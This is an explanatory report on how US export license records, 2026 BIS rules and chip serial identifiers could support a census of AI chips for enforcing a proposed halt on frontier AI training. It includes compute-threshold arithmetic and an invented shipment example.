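# Export license records and chip-level identifiers as ways of counting AI compute

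## What is the difference between a license record and a chip-level record?

An export license is a government permission to send a stated quantity of a controlled item to named parties abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses for advanced AI chips, so its files record how many chips particular foreign buyers had permission to receive. A chip-level record is an inventory with one entry per chip, each tied to an identifier such as a serial number. License files already exist, but a chip-level record that spans many owners and countries is so far mostly an idea in policy papers.

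The difference matters for proposals to halt frontier AI training, the training of the most capable models of the day. Enforcers would need to find the chips, and license records are an obvious place to start.

### From the chip to the data center

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. An H100 cost around $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a modern chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load.

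Two counts of the same shipment can differ by a factor of two, depending on what counts as one chip. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs, and each Blackwell package contains two dies, or pieces of silicon. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China through October 2025, he was counting dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts his figure to 3 million packages.

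Developers train large models on chips installed in larger systems. In the H100 generation, manufacturers commonly mounted eight chips in a server, and operators stacked the servers in racks. For Blackwell, the rack has become the usual product. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, part of a reference design for its GB300 systems, describes a rack with 18 trays of four chips each, for a total of 72 chips per rack and 576 across eight racks. The links that carry data between chips, both within and between racks, are called the interconnect, and they require a lot of equipment. For those eight racks, the same design includes 44 Ethernet switches in the core of the compute network, not counting the switches for storage and management.

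Chips networked closely enough to work on one training run form a cluster. A data center may hold one or more clusters, along with the power and cooling they need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at about $7 billion and its power needs at about 300 megawatts. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

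Since chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100 performs 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers, per second in a 16-bit number format. To convert other chips, analysts divide the chip's peak speed by the H100's speed in the same format and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit operations and finds that Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 8,000 TPUv7s come to about 18,400 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. A count such as "8,000 AI chips" also can't be converted without knowing the chip model.

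### What BIS licenses

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, sort controlled goods by classification number. High-performance AI chips fall under 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A license application includes a description of the goods, a quantity and the names of the parties, among other fields.

A consignee is a party that the license application names as receiving the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes an intermediate consignee, such as a forwarding agent that takes possession of the goods to deliver them, from the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad that receives them. The end-user, who uses the goods, may be the ultimate consignee or a different company.

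The names in a license record need not include the organization whose models run on the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. A cloud company can buy a shipment of chips and rent them out the day after installation. A company's address on an application is also not evidence of where the chips are installed. An unofficial copy of the application instructions on CustomsMobile shows that the form takes the purchaser's street address, and that address may well be an office.

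License records cover only exports that need a license. A rule proposal in the Federal Register (1999) lists two other ways goods can leave, under a license exception or under the designation "NLR" ("no license required"). License records also omit chips that stay in the United States, since these are not exports. This is a large gap in any count of the world's computing power, because Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. It puts China's share at about 10%, including chips that China makes for itself.

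### What a halt would be

No government has agreed to halt frontier training, but the proposals for a halt are detailed enough to show what records it would require. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the main goal as stopping AI capabilities from advancing globally, and distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict post-training (further training of a finished model) and inference (running a model). A country could have a strong capacity to restrict one of these activities and very little capacity to restrict another.

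*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting work toward superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 total FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Each country would also have to keep every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller sets might have to move their chips to a bigger site. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

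A single shipment matters because, on the same assumptions, 8,000 H100s in one cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

### One shipment in two records

In an invented example, an exporter sends 8,000 H100s to a cloud company, Example Cloud, in a country for which the sale needs a license. The essentials of the license record fit on one line.

| Item | Quantity | Ultimate consignee |
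|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 AI chips (3A090) | 8,000 | Example Cloud Ltd |

Eight chips to a server makes 1,000 servers. Suppose the company puts four servers in each rack and splits the racks between two sites, 150 at North and 100 at South. North should then hold 4,800 chips and South 3,200. An inspector who reads the identifiers at both sites, North on May 4 and South a week later, might bring back a list that includes these rows, together with an older sighting for a chip that did not turn up:

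| Identifier | Model | Site | Rack | Cluster | Last seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001 | H100 | North | N-001 | North-1 | May 4, 2026 |
| 00002 | H100 | North | N-001 | North-1 | May 4, 2026 |
| 04321 | H100 | North | N-136 | North-1 | May 4, 2026 |
| 04321 | H100 | South | S-086 | South-1 | May 11, 2026 |
| 04801 | H100 | South | S-001 | South-1 | May 11, 2026 |
| 07521 | H100 | South | S-086 | South-1 | January 12, 2026 |

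The inspector counted 4,800 chips at North and 3,200 at South, and the sum matches the 8,000 on the license. But chip 04321 appears in both counts. Suppose 479 others do too, because the company trucked 15 racks from North to South in the week between the visits. Those racks replaced 15 others that had stood at South in January and have since gone somewhere else. The two sites therefore hold only 7,520 chips, and 480 are missing.

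Neither the license record nor two accurate chip counts could reveal this. Identifiers would reveal it at once, provided that the inspector reads them from the hardware and nobody has copied or swapped them. They also show which 480 chips to look for. Under the treaty draft's assumptions, a separate cluster of 480 H100s would reach the prohibited level in a little over three weeks.

A repeated identifier lets the inspector ask the company about a specific rack by number. It does not prove bad faith, because the company may have moved the racks for an ordinary reason, or a clerk may have typed a number twice.

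Other questions also require an entry for each chip, such as whether the chip a reseller offers in June came from this shipment, whether the server that came back from repair is the one that went out, and which chips are in a warehouse and which share a network with thousands of others. Disposal records need identifiers too. The treaty draft treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and if the certificate doesn't identify the chip, an owner could use one pile of scrap to write off two sets of chips.

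Even a perfect list leaves some questions open. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) treats a chip's location, its user's legitimacy and the purpose of its work as separate things to verify, each with its own methods. The invented table covers location. It doesn't show what the chips compute, and it omits any chip that nobody entered.

### Why a halt depends more on the difference

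Officials decide whether to license a sale before the chips ship. They need to know the item, the quantity, the buyer and the declared purpose. In a sale of 8,000 interchangeable chips, it matters little to their decision which chip goes into which rack, and in many cases nobody will have settled that yet.

BIS uses its license files to help find out what happens to chips after it issues a license. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists trade and licensing data among the bureau's sources for spotting diversion (the movement of chips to a place or user that the authorization did not allow). He also lists intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. Chips may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and each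 handover gives smugglers a chance to divert them. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise does not expect enforcement to stop all smuggling, and he describes its aim as detecting and disrupting the large smuggling rings.

A halt can tolerate much less loss than export controls can. The treaty draft's commentary states that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Even under a less strict standard, an export-control office that catches half of the large smuggling rings is doing reasonably well, but a halt that loses track of half of the diverted chips may leave someone with enough of them for a prohibited run.

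A halt also needs current information. Chips on a 2024 license may now be in storage, in use, in another country or scrapped. A halt census, an inventory used to enforce and verify a halt, has to record where the chips were on a recent date and then be kept up to date. The treaty draft allows 120 days for the first register and requires a new version at least every 90 days. Each register must give the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, with "serial or other unique identifiers where available". The phrase "where available" lets a country file a register that lacks some of the identifiers needed to catch double counting.

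*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers register each high-performance chip when they make it, and that a central database log its serial number, owners, declared use and every transfer. This would make future chips somewhat easier for inspectors to trace, but it would not help with the millions already in service. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if existing hardware becomes too hard to track. Chips also become harder to collect later as sellers spread them among more small buyers.

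Not every site needs a full list of serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras to make sure that the declared chips stay there. If the cameras work and the site has few doors, an accurate count can largely replace a list of 8,000 serial numbers, because the cameras would record any chips moved in or out by truck. Identifiers are worth recording when chips move between sites or months pass between visits. Most chips shipped under an export license are in one of those situations at least part of the time.

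## What would a halt on frontier training need to know about AI chips?

Among the published proposals for a halt, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what an inventory of AI chips should contain. Its Article V sets up a register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with fields for location, type, quantity, interconnects, and identifiers where these exist. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses, but the list is specific enough to test because each field is needed for some step of enforcement.

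### Which chips a country would list

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, so a set of slower chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total also counts. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together on a job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, and so would a single 72-chip Nvidia rack. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own enough chips to have to declare them.

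### What each field is for

Inspectors first need each cluster's location, since they can't install cameras or measure power use at a site they can't find. Scher and colleagues suggest that a team should be able to get from an airport with international flights to any listed cluster within 12 hours. Remote methods can't replace the address yet. Software on a chip might report its position, but today's chips would need an update that owners could decline to install.

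The chip type determines whether a cluster belongs on the list and how long a banned training run would take on it. For example, eight of Google's TPUv7s exceed the limit, while 16 H100s do not.

An authority can use chip quantities to compare what owners declare with what they bought. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server manufacturers and distributors, and check the declared clusters against them. If buyers in a country acquired 100,000 chips and declare 90,000, the authority has 10,000 to look for. Export license files could supply some of the purchase figures, for the chips that needed a license.

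An inspector who finds 1,000 H100s in a hall also needs to know how the chips are connected. They may be 125 separate servers, each running a finished model for customers, or one machine capable of training a new model. The treaty would let officials restrict the bandwidth between chips so that a site can run models but not train them. Without a record of the interconnects, an inspector couldn't tell whether a site had added links since the last visit.

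Identifiers make it possible to track individual chips from one version of the register to the next. Without them, two successive versions could show the same total for a site even though the owner had replaced some of the chips there, as Example Cloud did at its South site in the invented example.

The list has no field for the owner or the user of the chips, which are among the first things an exporter has to state on a license application. The registry proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes both owners and declared uses. An owner's name would help inspectors enforce a halt because they need someone to question when they find a gap. The declared use is less useful on its own because someone still has to check it. Under the treaty draft, inspectors would learn about use in other ways, such as measuring power and network traffic or rerunning some of an operator's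 declared work.

### Moved chips and broken chips

A register updated every 90 days misses changes between updates, so Article V adds rules for moving chips. A country would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and a technical body created by the treaty would have to approve it. The body would normally approve sales between member countries but not sales to non-members. Inspectors could watch the move. When chips cross a border, both governments and the technical body would agree on the route, who holds the chips along the way and who receives them. In an emergency, a country could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

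Most of these rules require someone to tell individual chips apart, since a smuggler could swap working H100s for dead ones in transit.

Owners could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If a company with 8,000 H100s could write off 1% of them without proof, 80 chips would go uncounted. The treaty draft prevents this by requiring a destruction certificate. Owners couldn't destroy chips without oversight or sell parts from them without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

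### The first 120 days

An appendix to the draft has a different timetable from the 120 days in Article V. Under it, the authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners should also have reported all smaller clusters by day 100, but the authorities have until the second year to find unreported clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

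Starting with the largest clusters makes sense, because 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. The end of the timetable is harder to defend, because the appendix calculates that 100 H100s reach the limit in 117 days. An unreported cluster slightly below that size could complete a banned run more than a year before the search is due to end.

### How many chips can a census miss?

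A census doesn't have to be perfect. How many chips it can afford to miss depends on how long the missing ones would need for a banned run. If the run takes C FLOP and the evader has time T, the number of hidden chips required is:

N = C / (p × u × T)

Here p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that peak that the chip achieves in training. Suppose an H100 achieves about 40% of its 16-bit peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, it completes about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP. Completing 10^24 FLOP in a year would therefore take roughly 80 H100s.

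Proposals differ widely on C. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight of them and finds numerical limits in four. The treaty draft has the lowest cap on new training, at 10^24 FLOP, and a separate cap of 10^23 on further training of models that predate the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* with a strict cap of 10^25, but the paper itself gives that number as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They list both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) with a cap of 10^27 and a licensing requirement from 10^25.

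The table shows roughly how many hidden H100s it would take to complete a run at each cap. The first two result columns use the speed above, and the last uses the faster speed that the treaty draft assumes.

| Cap (FLOP) | Where it appears | Hidden H100s, one year | Hidden H100s, 90 days | Hidden H100s, one year at the draft's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Treaty draft, further training of older models | 8 | 32 | 3 |
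| 10^24 | Treaty draft, new models | 80 | 320 | 32 |
| 10^25 | Global registry proposal | 800 | 3,200 | 320 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 80,000 | 320,000 | 32,000 |

The 480 chips missing from the invented shipment to Example Cloud matter more if the cap on training compute is low. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in two months, 10^25 in about 20 months and 10^27 in some 165 years. An authority enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP could treat the loss as an ordinary smuggling case, but under a cap of 10^24 it would be an emergency.

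### Checking the draft's arithmetic

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training runs require approval. This again assumes an 8-bit format at 50% of peak speed. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so half of its 8-bit peak equals its full 16-bit peak. At that speed, 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate is correct under these assumptions.

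The paper calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the same cluster needs 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and about five years, instead of two, for 10^24. The optimistic speed is probably the better choice for planning a census, since a government that hides chips will also hire people who can run them well.

The 16-chip limit suits the cap on further training less well. A set of exactly 16 H100s stays off the register, but on the draft's assumptions it would reach the cap of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Even a perfect register would therefore omit clusters that could break this cap several times a year. Five such sets hold 80 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year. The treaty would forbid owners to pool these sets or rotate them among sites, and countries would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues decided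 against registering every sale because they expect few loose chips to remain once the larger clusters are registered.

### Absolute numbers and shares

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are answering the objection that the existing stock hardly matters because new production will soon dwarf it. The world has about 20 million AI chips, so a census that can miss only 80 must account for all but four in a million. At a cap of 10^25 it can miss about 40 in a million, and at 10^27 about four in a thousand. These shares are rough because the 20 million include chips slower and faster than the H100.

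A standard that sounds strict can be weak. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a banned run take more than a hundred times as long. Suppose a country owns a million H100s and inspectors find 99% of them. A banned run on the remaining 10,000 would take a hundred times as long as on the full million, but it would still reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

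Public knowledge of AI chips is far less accurate than a halt would require. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 12 times as many as are needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year, and more than 10,000 times as many as are needed for 10^24. It is very unlikely that one group holds all of these chips, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public does. The public knows less about where chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for about 15% of the chips.

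The formula counts chips that work on the same run, so it matters where the missing ones went. If a hundred universities each lose track of one eight-chip server, the census is short by 800 chips, but nobody has gained the means for a banned run. If one smuggler buys all hundred servers, the shortfall is the same, but the smuggler now has the means for one. Clerical errors tend to scatter missing chips, while deliberate diversion tends to concentrate them. A national total doesn't show this difference, so an inspector has to trace particular chips to find it.

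### How much time an evader has

The 90-day column of the table applies if inspectors can find hidden chips within 90 days. An evader who expects discovery that soon needs four times as many chips as one who has a full year, so faster detection makes a less accurate count acceptable. But updating the register every 90 days doesn't guarantee detection in 90 days. Inspectors could notice when a listed chip disappears from the register, but updates wouldn't reveal a chip that no owner ever declared. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last for decades, and eight H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in ten years if they kept working.

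The same arithmetic applies to declared chips. Eighty H100s running for a year do as much work as 8,000 running for under four days. A declared site with 8,000 H100s could pass the cap of 10^24 over an unsupervised long weekend, even if every serial number on its list were correct. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which data centers log what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a banned run. This accounting requires an inventory of chips to establish the total number of hours to explain.

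### What happens if a census misses 80 chips

A census that missed 80 H100s could let someone break the treaty, but probably not build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current methods, to leave a margin for better methods. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. A census could therefore miss more than 80 H100s before a disaster became possible. If the dangerous level today were 10^26 FLOP, reaching it would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year.

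However, nobody knows what level is dangerous, as the draft acknowledges, so a census designed around the legal cap has a safety margin of unknown size. Governments might reasonably accept a less accurate census if they believe the margin is wide, but they would be relying on a number that no one can currently measure.

### Would a list of the large sites be enough?

A less demanding view is that a halt needs records only of the large sites. This has practical appeal because most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, and governments could leave universities and small companies alone. Scher and Thiergart consider a favorable case in which inspectors watch only the world's 50 largest data centers. They also think that searching for data centers, instead of tracking chips, might work if only sites above 50,000 chips mattered. But they expect that inspectors will have to monitor much more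 than these large sites, especially as time passes.

Whether the view holds depends mainly on the cap. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, an evader needs 80,000 H100s, and a single site of that size is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outside observers can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them. That many H100s complete about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A list of the large sites could therefore support the caps of Miotti and Aguirre, with some margin. It couldn't support a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which 800 H100s can reach in a year, and it would be almost irrelevant to a cap of 10^24.

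Both of these proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, and a register could use that limit as its cut-off. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, regulation begins at 10^17 FLOP per second for Miotti and 10^18 for Aguirre, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A banned run would be hard to complete below either cut-off, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, although it would reach the licensing level of 10^25 in under ten months. A register for these proposals could therefore be much shorter than the one in the treaty draft.

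Evaders can use up the margin at 10^27 by taking more time or using more sites. A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s would finish in about eight years. A government could also divide the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and argue that a state determined to cheat could afford such a run even if it cost 30% more than a run in one place. If training across sites works this well, inspectors would have to look for the small sites too, even under the highest cap.

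A halt weakens another argument for watching only the large sites. The argument is that whoever has the most computing power usually builds the most capable models, so if only the best models of the moment are dangerous, smaller clusters can be left for later. But when the leading developers stop, the frontier stays where it is, and a group with hidden chips can catch up as training methods improve.

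Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes a run of 10^27 FLOP on 80,000 H100s today could be matched with about 27,000 H100s after one year and about 9,000 after two. Outside observers can't reliably find a site with only 9,000. If a halt began with a short list of large sites, the list would have to be extended within a couple of years, or the risk from unlisted sites would grow.

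The treaty draft would also restrict research into better training methods, partly to slow this decline. Its writers expect some progress to continue anyway, so they would let the technical body test new models and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by the leading governments. They mention a possible limit of 8 H100-equivalents, under which any set of chips larger than one standard H100 server would have to be registered.

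## What does an export license record contain?

The US paperwork for a sale of AI chips consists mainly of a license application, the license, an electronic filing for each shipment and the files the exporter keeps afterwards. These documents describe the goods and the companies fairly well but contain much less about the building where the chips end up. Their standard contents don't include a serial number for each chip. Two rules from 2026 add information about who uses the chips but don't help an inspector tell one chip from another.

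### The application

In the invented example, the exporter wants to send 8,000 H100s to Example Cloud. It applies on form BIS-748P, the Multi-Purpose Application, normally through SNAP-R, the bureau's online system. The exporter enters the chips' classification number, model, quantity, price and intended use, along with the names and addresses of the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the other parties to the sale.

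BIS learns from this what kind of chip the exporter wants to sell and how many, which are two of the fields in the treaty draft's register. It learns less about location, since the addresses may be those of offices and the exporter can complete the form without mentioning North or South or how many chips will go to each. Officials can ask for more before they decide, so some files may well describe the sites, but an authority enforcing a halt couldn't rely on every file doing so.

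The form has no separate field for serial numbers. Exporters would often be unable to fill one in, because they may apply before the manufacturer has made the chips.

### What an application for China adds

Since January 2026, some applications to sell chips to China have also had to include a long set of certifications. This requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter supplies the certifications.

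Some of these concern the chip model. The exporter must state its processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and "interconnect bandwidth". Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which data can move in and out of one chip over all its connections, which is different from what the interconnect field in the treaty draft's register measures. An H200 has the same figure in a lone server as in a cluster of 10,000. Officials can use the figure to judge what a buyer could build with the chips, but an inspector would have to look at the cables to learn what the buyer built.

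The exporter must also report how many units of the same product it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. BIS needs this figure because it caps exports of a product to China and Macau at half the total computing power of the units shipped to those US customers. If a company had shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers, it could export up to 50,000 in total. License files therefore include some information about chips that stayed in the United States, although the rule requires only a total for each product, without customers' names or addresses.

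The most useful additions for a halt concern who uses the chips. If the Chinese buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter has to list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also has to describe how the buyer will screen customers and verify that, unless BIS agrees, the buyer won't pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips to users the license doesn't mention.

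This would supplement the treaty draft's register, which omits users. But the list is a forecast made before the chips shipped. A cloud company gains and loses customers all the time, and the rule doesn't require anyone to match a customer to particular chips.

The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security. This description probably gives BIS a better idea of the building than a head-office address would. The rule doesn't specify whether it must include the site's address or the number of chips planned for each building.

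Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose a representative sample to test instead of testing every chip. The laboratory's certificate is good evidence that a batch contains H200s and not faster chips. It doesn't identify the individual chips, and the rule doesn't require the laboratory to record their serial numbers.

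BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 additional applications a year. Even if exporters complete all of them carefully, these more detailed records will cover only a small part of the world's AI chips.

### The license and its conditions

If BIS approves the sale, the license lists the approved goods and quantity, the parties, an expiry date and any conditions. Most of this comes from the application, so if the application gives a vague address, the license will too. Until the license expires, the exporter can ship the chips all at once or in batches, but doesn't have to ship any.

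If any license document requires serial numbers, the requirement is most likely in the license conditions. BIS can condition approval on resale limits or reports after delivery, and it could also require a list of the chips. The certifications in the January rule don't include such a list. BIS doesn't publish individual licenses, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever required one for a particular sale of AI chips. A US authority preparing a halt could read the licenses to find out, and it should do so early, because lists for even a few of the largest sales would save inspectors a lot of work.

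### The shipment and the exporter's files

When the chips leave, the exporter or its agent files a report in the government's Automated Export System. The filing gives the quantity and value of the goods, the date of export, the destination country, the consignee and the license number. If the exporter sends Example Cloud's chips in four shipments of 2,000, there should be four filings, each with its own date. These filings are better evidence for a census than the license because they cover chips the exporter has actually sent.

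The filing is less exact about the type of chip. It contains a tariff code and a short description, and the person who fills it in decides whether to write "H100". Officials can use the license number to look up the model, but not for an export that needed no license. The filing has no field for chip serial numbers or for the network the chips will join, and the consignee's address may again be an office.

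The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that a license application takes about 30 minutes to complete and a filing in the export system takes about 3 minutes. An exporter could report 8,000 serial numbers that quickly only by attaching a data file.

The exporter must then keep its records of the transaction for five years. These typically include the contract, invoices, shipping papers and letters between the parties. They are the most promising place to look for serial numbers, because a seller may print them on a packing list or store them for warranty claims, though this varies by seller. The files stay with the companies until officials request them, so an authority would have to collect them from each exporter and put them into a common format.

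A five-year retention period is short for counting AI chips. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and an exporter that shipped some that year may be free to discard the records in 2027, when many of the chips could still be running. If governments wanted to use these records in a halt, they would need to order companies to preserve them well before it began.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad

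All of these documents concern the sale or shipment of chips. Renting computing power abroad doesn't involve a shipment, and for years it didn't require a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm alert, quotes earlier BIS advice that computing services fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country, although the exact legal position was unsettled.

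The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. (The rule uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, to mean AI.) It requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a data center that provides a large volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data center may be anywhere in the world.

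#### How much computing power counts

The threshold is 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 in 16-bit format has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824, so it takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

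The threshold applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, regardless of the site's size. Example Cloud's 8,000 H100s amount to about 127 million TPP. It could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the limit, but it would need a license to rent out 800. A data center with 100,000 chips and no such customers would need no license under this part of the rule.

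The threshold is high for enforcing a halt. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, 750 H100s would reach the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks and 10^25 in a little over a year. An authority that enforced the lower cap couldn't rely on these licenses to find the customers it was worried about.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" count together if a physical or digital network lets them work as a single pool. Operators with several sites now have a legal reason to establish which of them are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that they also consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. This separation may make it easier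 for an inspector to see which equipment those companies use.

#### Chips that are already on site

The rule can require a license even when the chips don't move. Suppose Example Cloud buys its H100s to serve European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as requiring a license, even though the chips stay in their racks. The data center's owner or operator may have to apply. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale, so license records could also include buyers of second-hand chips.

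Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have a separate deadline. They must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule leaves unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

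The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. To use the exemption, a company must submit an online report, so BIS should learn of some large users even where it requires no license.

#### What new information the rule puts on record

License applications from data centers already in operation are probably the most valuable new source. Until now, license files have described what exporters planned to deliver. An operator that applies in January 2027 already has the chips in place and knows who rents them. BIS could ask it for an exact site address and a current chip count, which older files often lack.

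Suppliers also have to find out what checks a data center makes on its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers, directly or through other companies. They must be able to show BIS what they learned. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to answer. This gives suppliers a strong reason to keep good records, but most of the records will stay in company files unless officials request them.

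The checks may have to go beyond the data center's direct customers. Holland & Knight note that, under the rule's preamble, a license can be necessary when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company. The data center's operator would then need to know who its customer works for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information.

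When a supplier sells chips without a license, it must warn the recipient about later changes of use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain when the recipient would need a license and that the recipient must obtain it. The notice helps BIS prove later that an operator knew the rules, but it doesn't record where the chips are.

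The rule also creates a monthly report, and this is the closest thing in it to an inventory. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

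- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the detailed export classification
- the product name and SKU
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a seller's code for a product. It can distinguish two versions of a server that have nearly the same name, so it identifies the type of chip more clearly than many export filings do. But all units of the same product share the code. If a US cloud company received 8,000 H100s in Malaysia, the report could list one SKU and a quantity of 8,000, which wouldn't let an inspector tell whether a chip found in another country had come from that sale.

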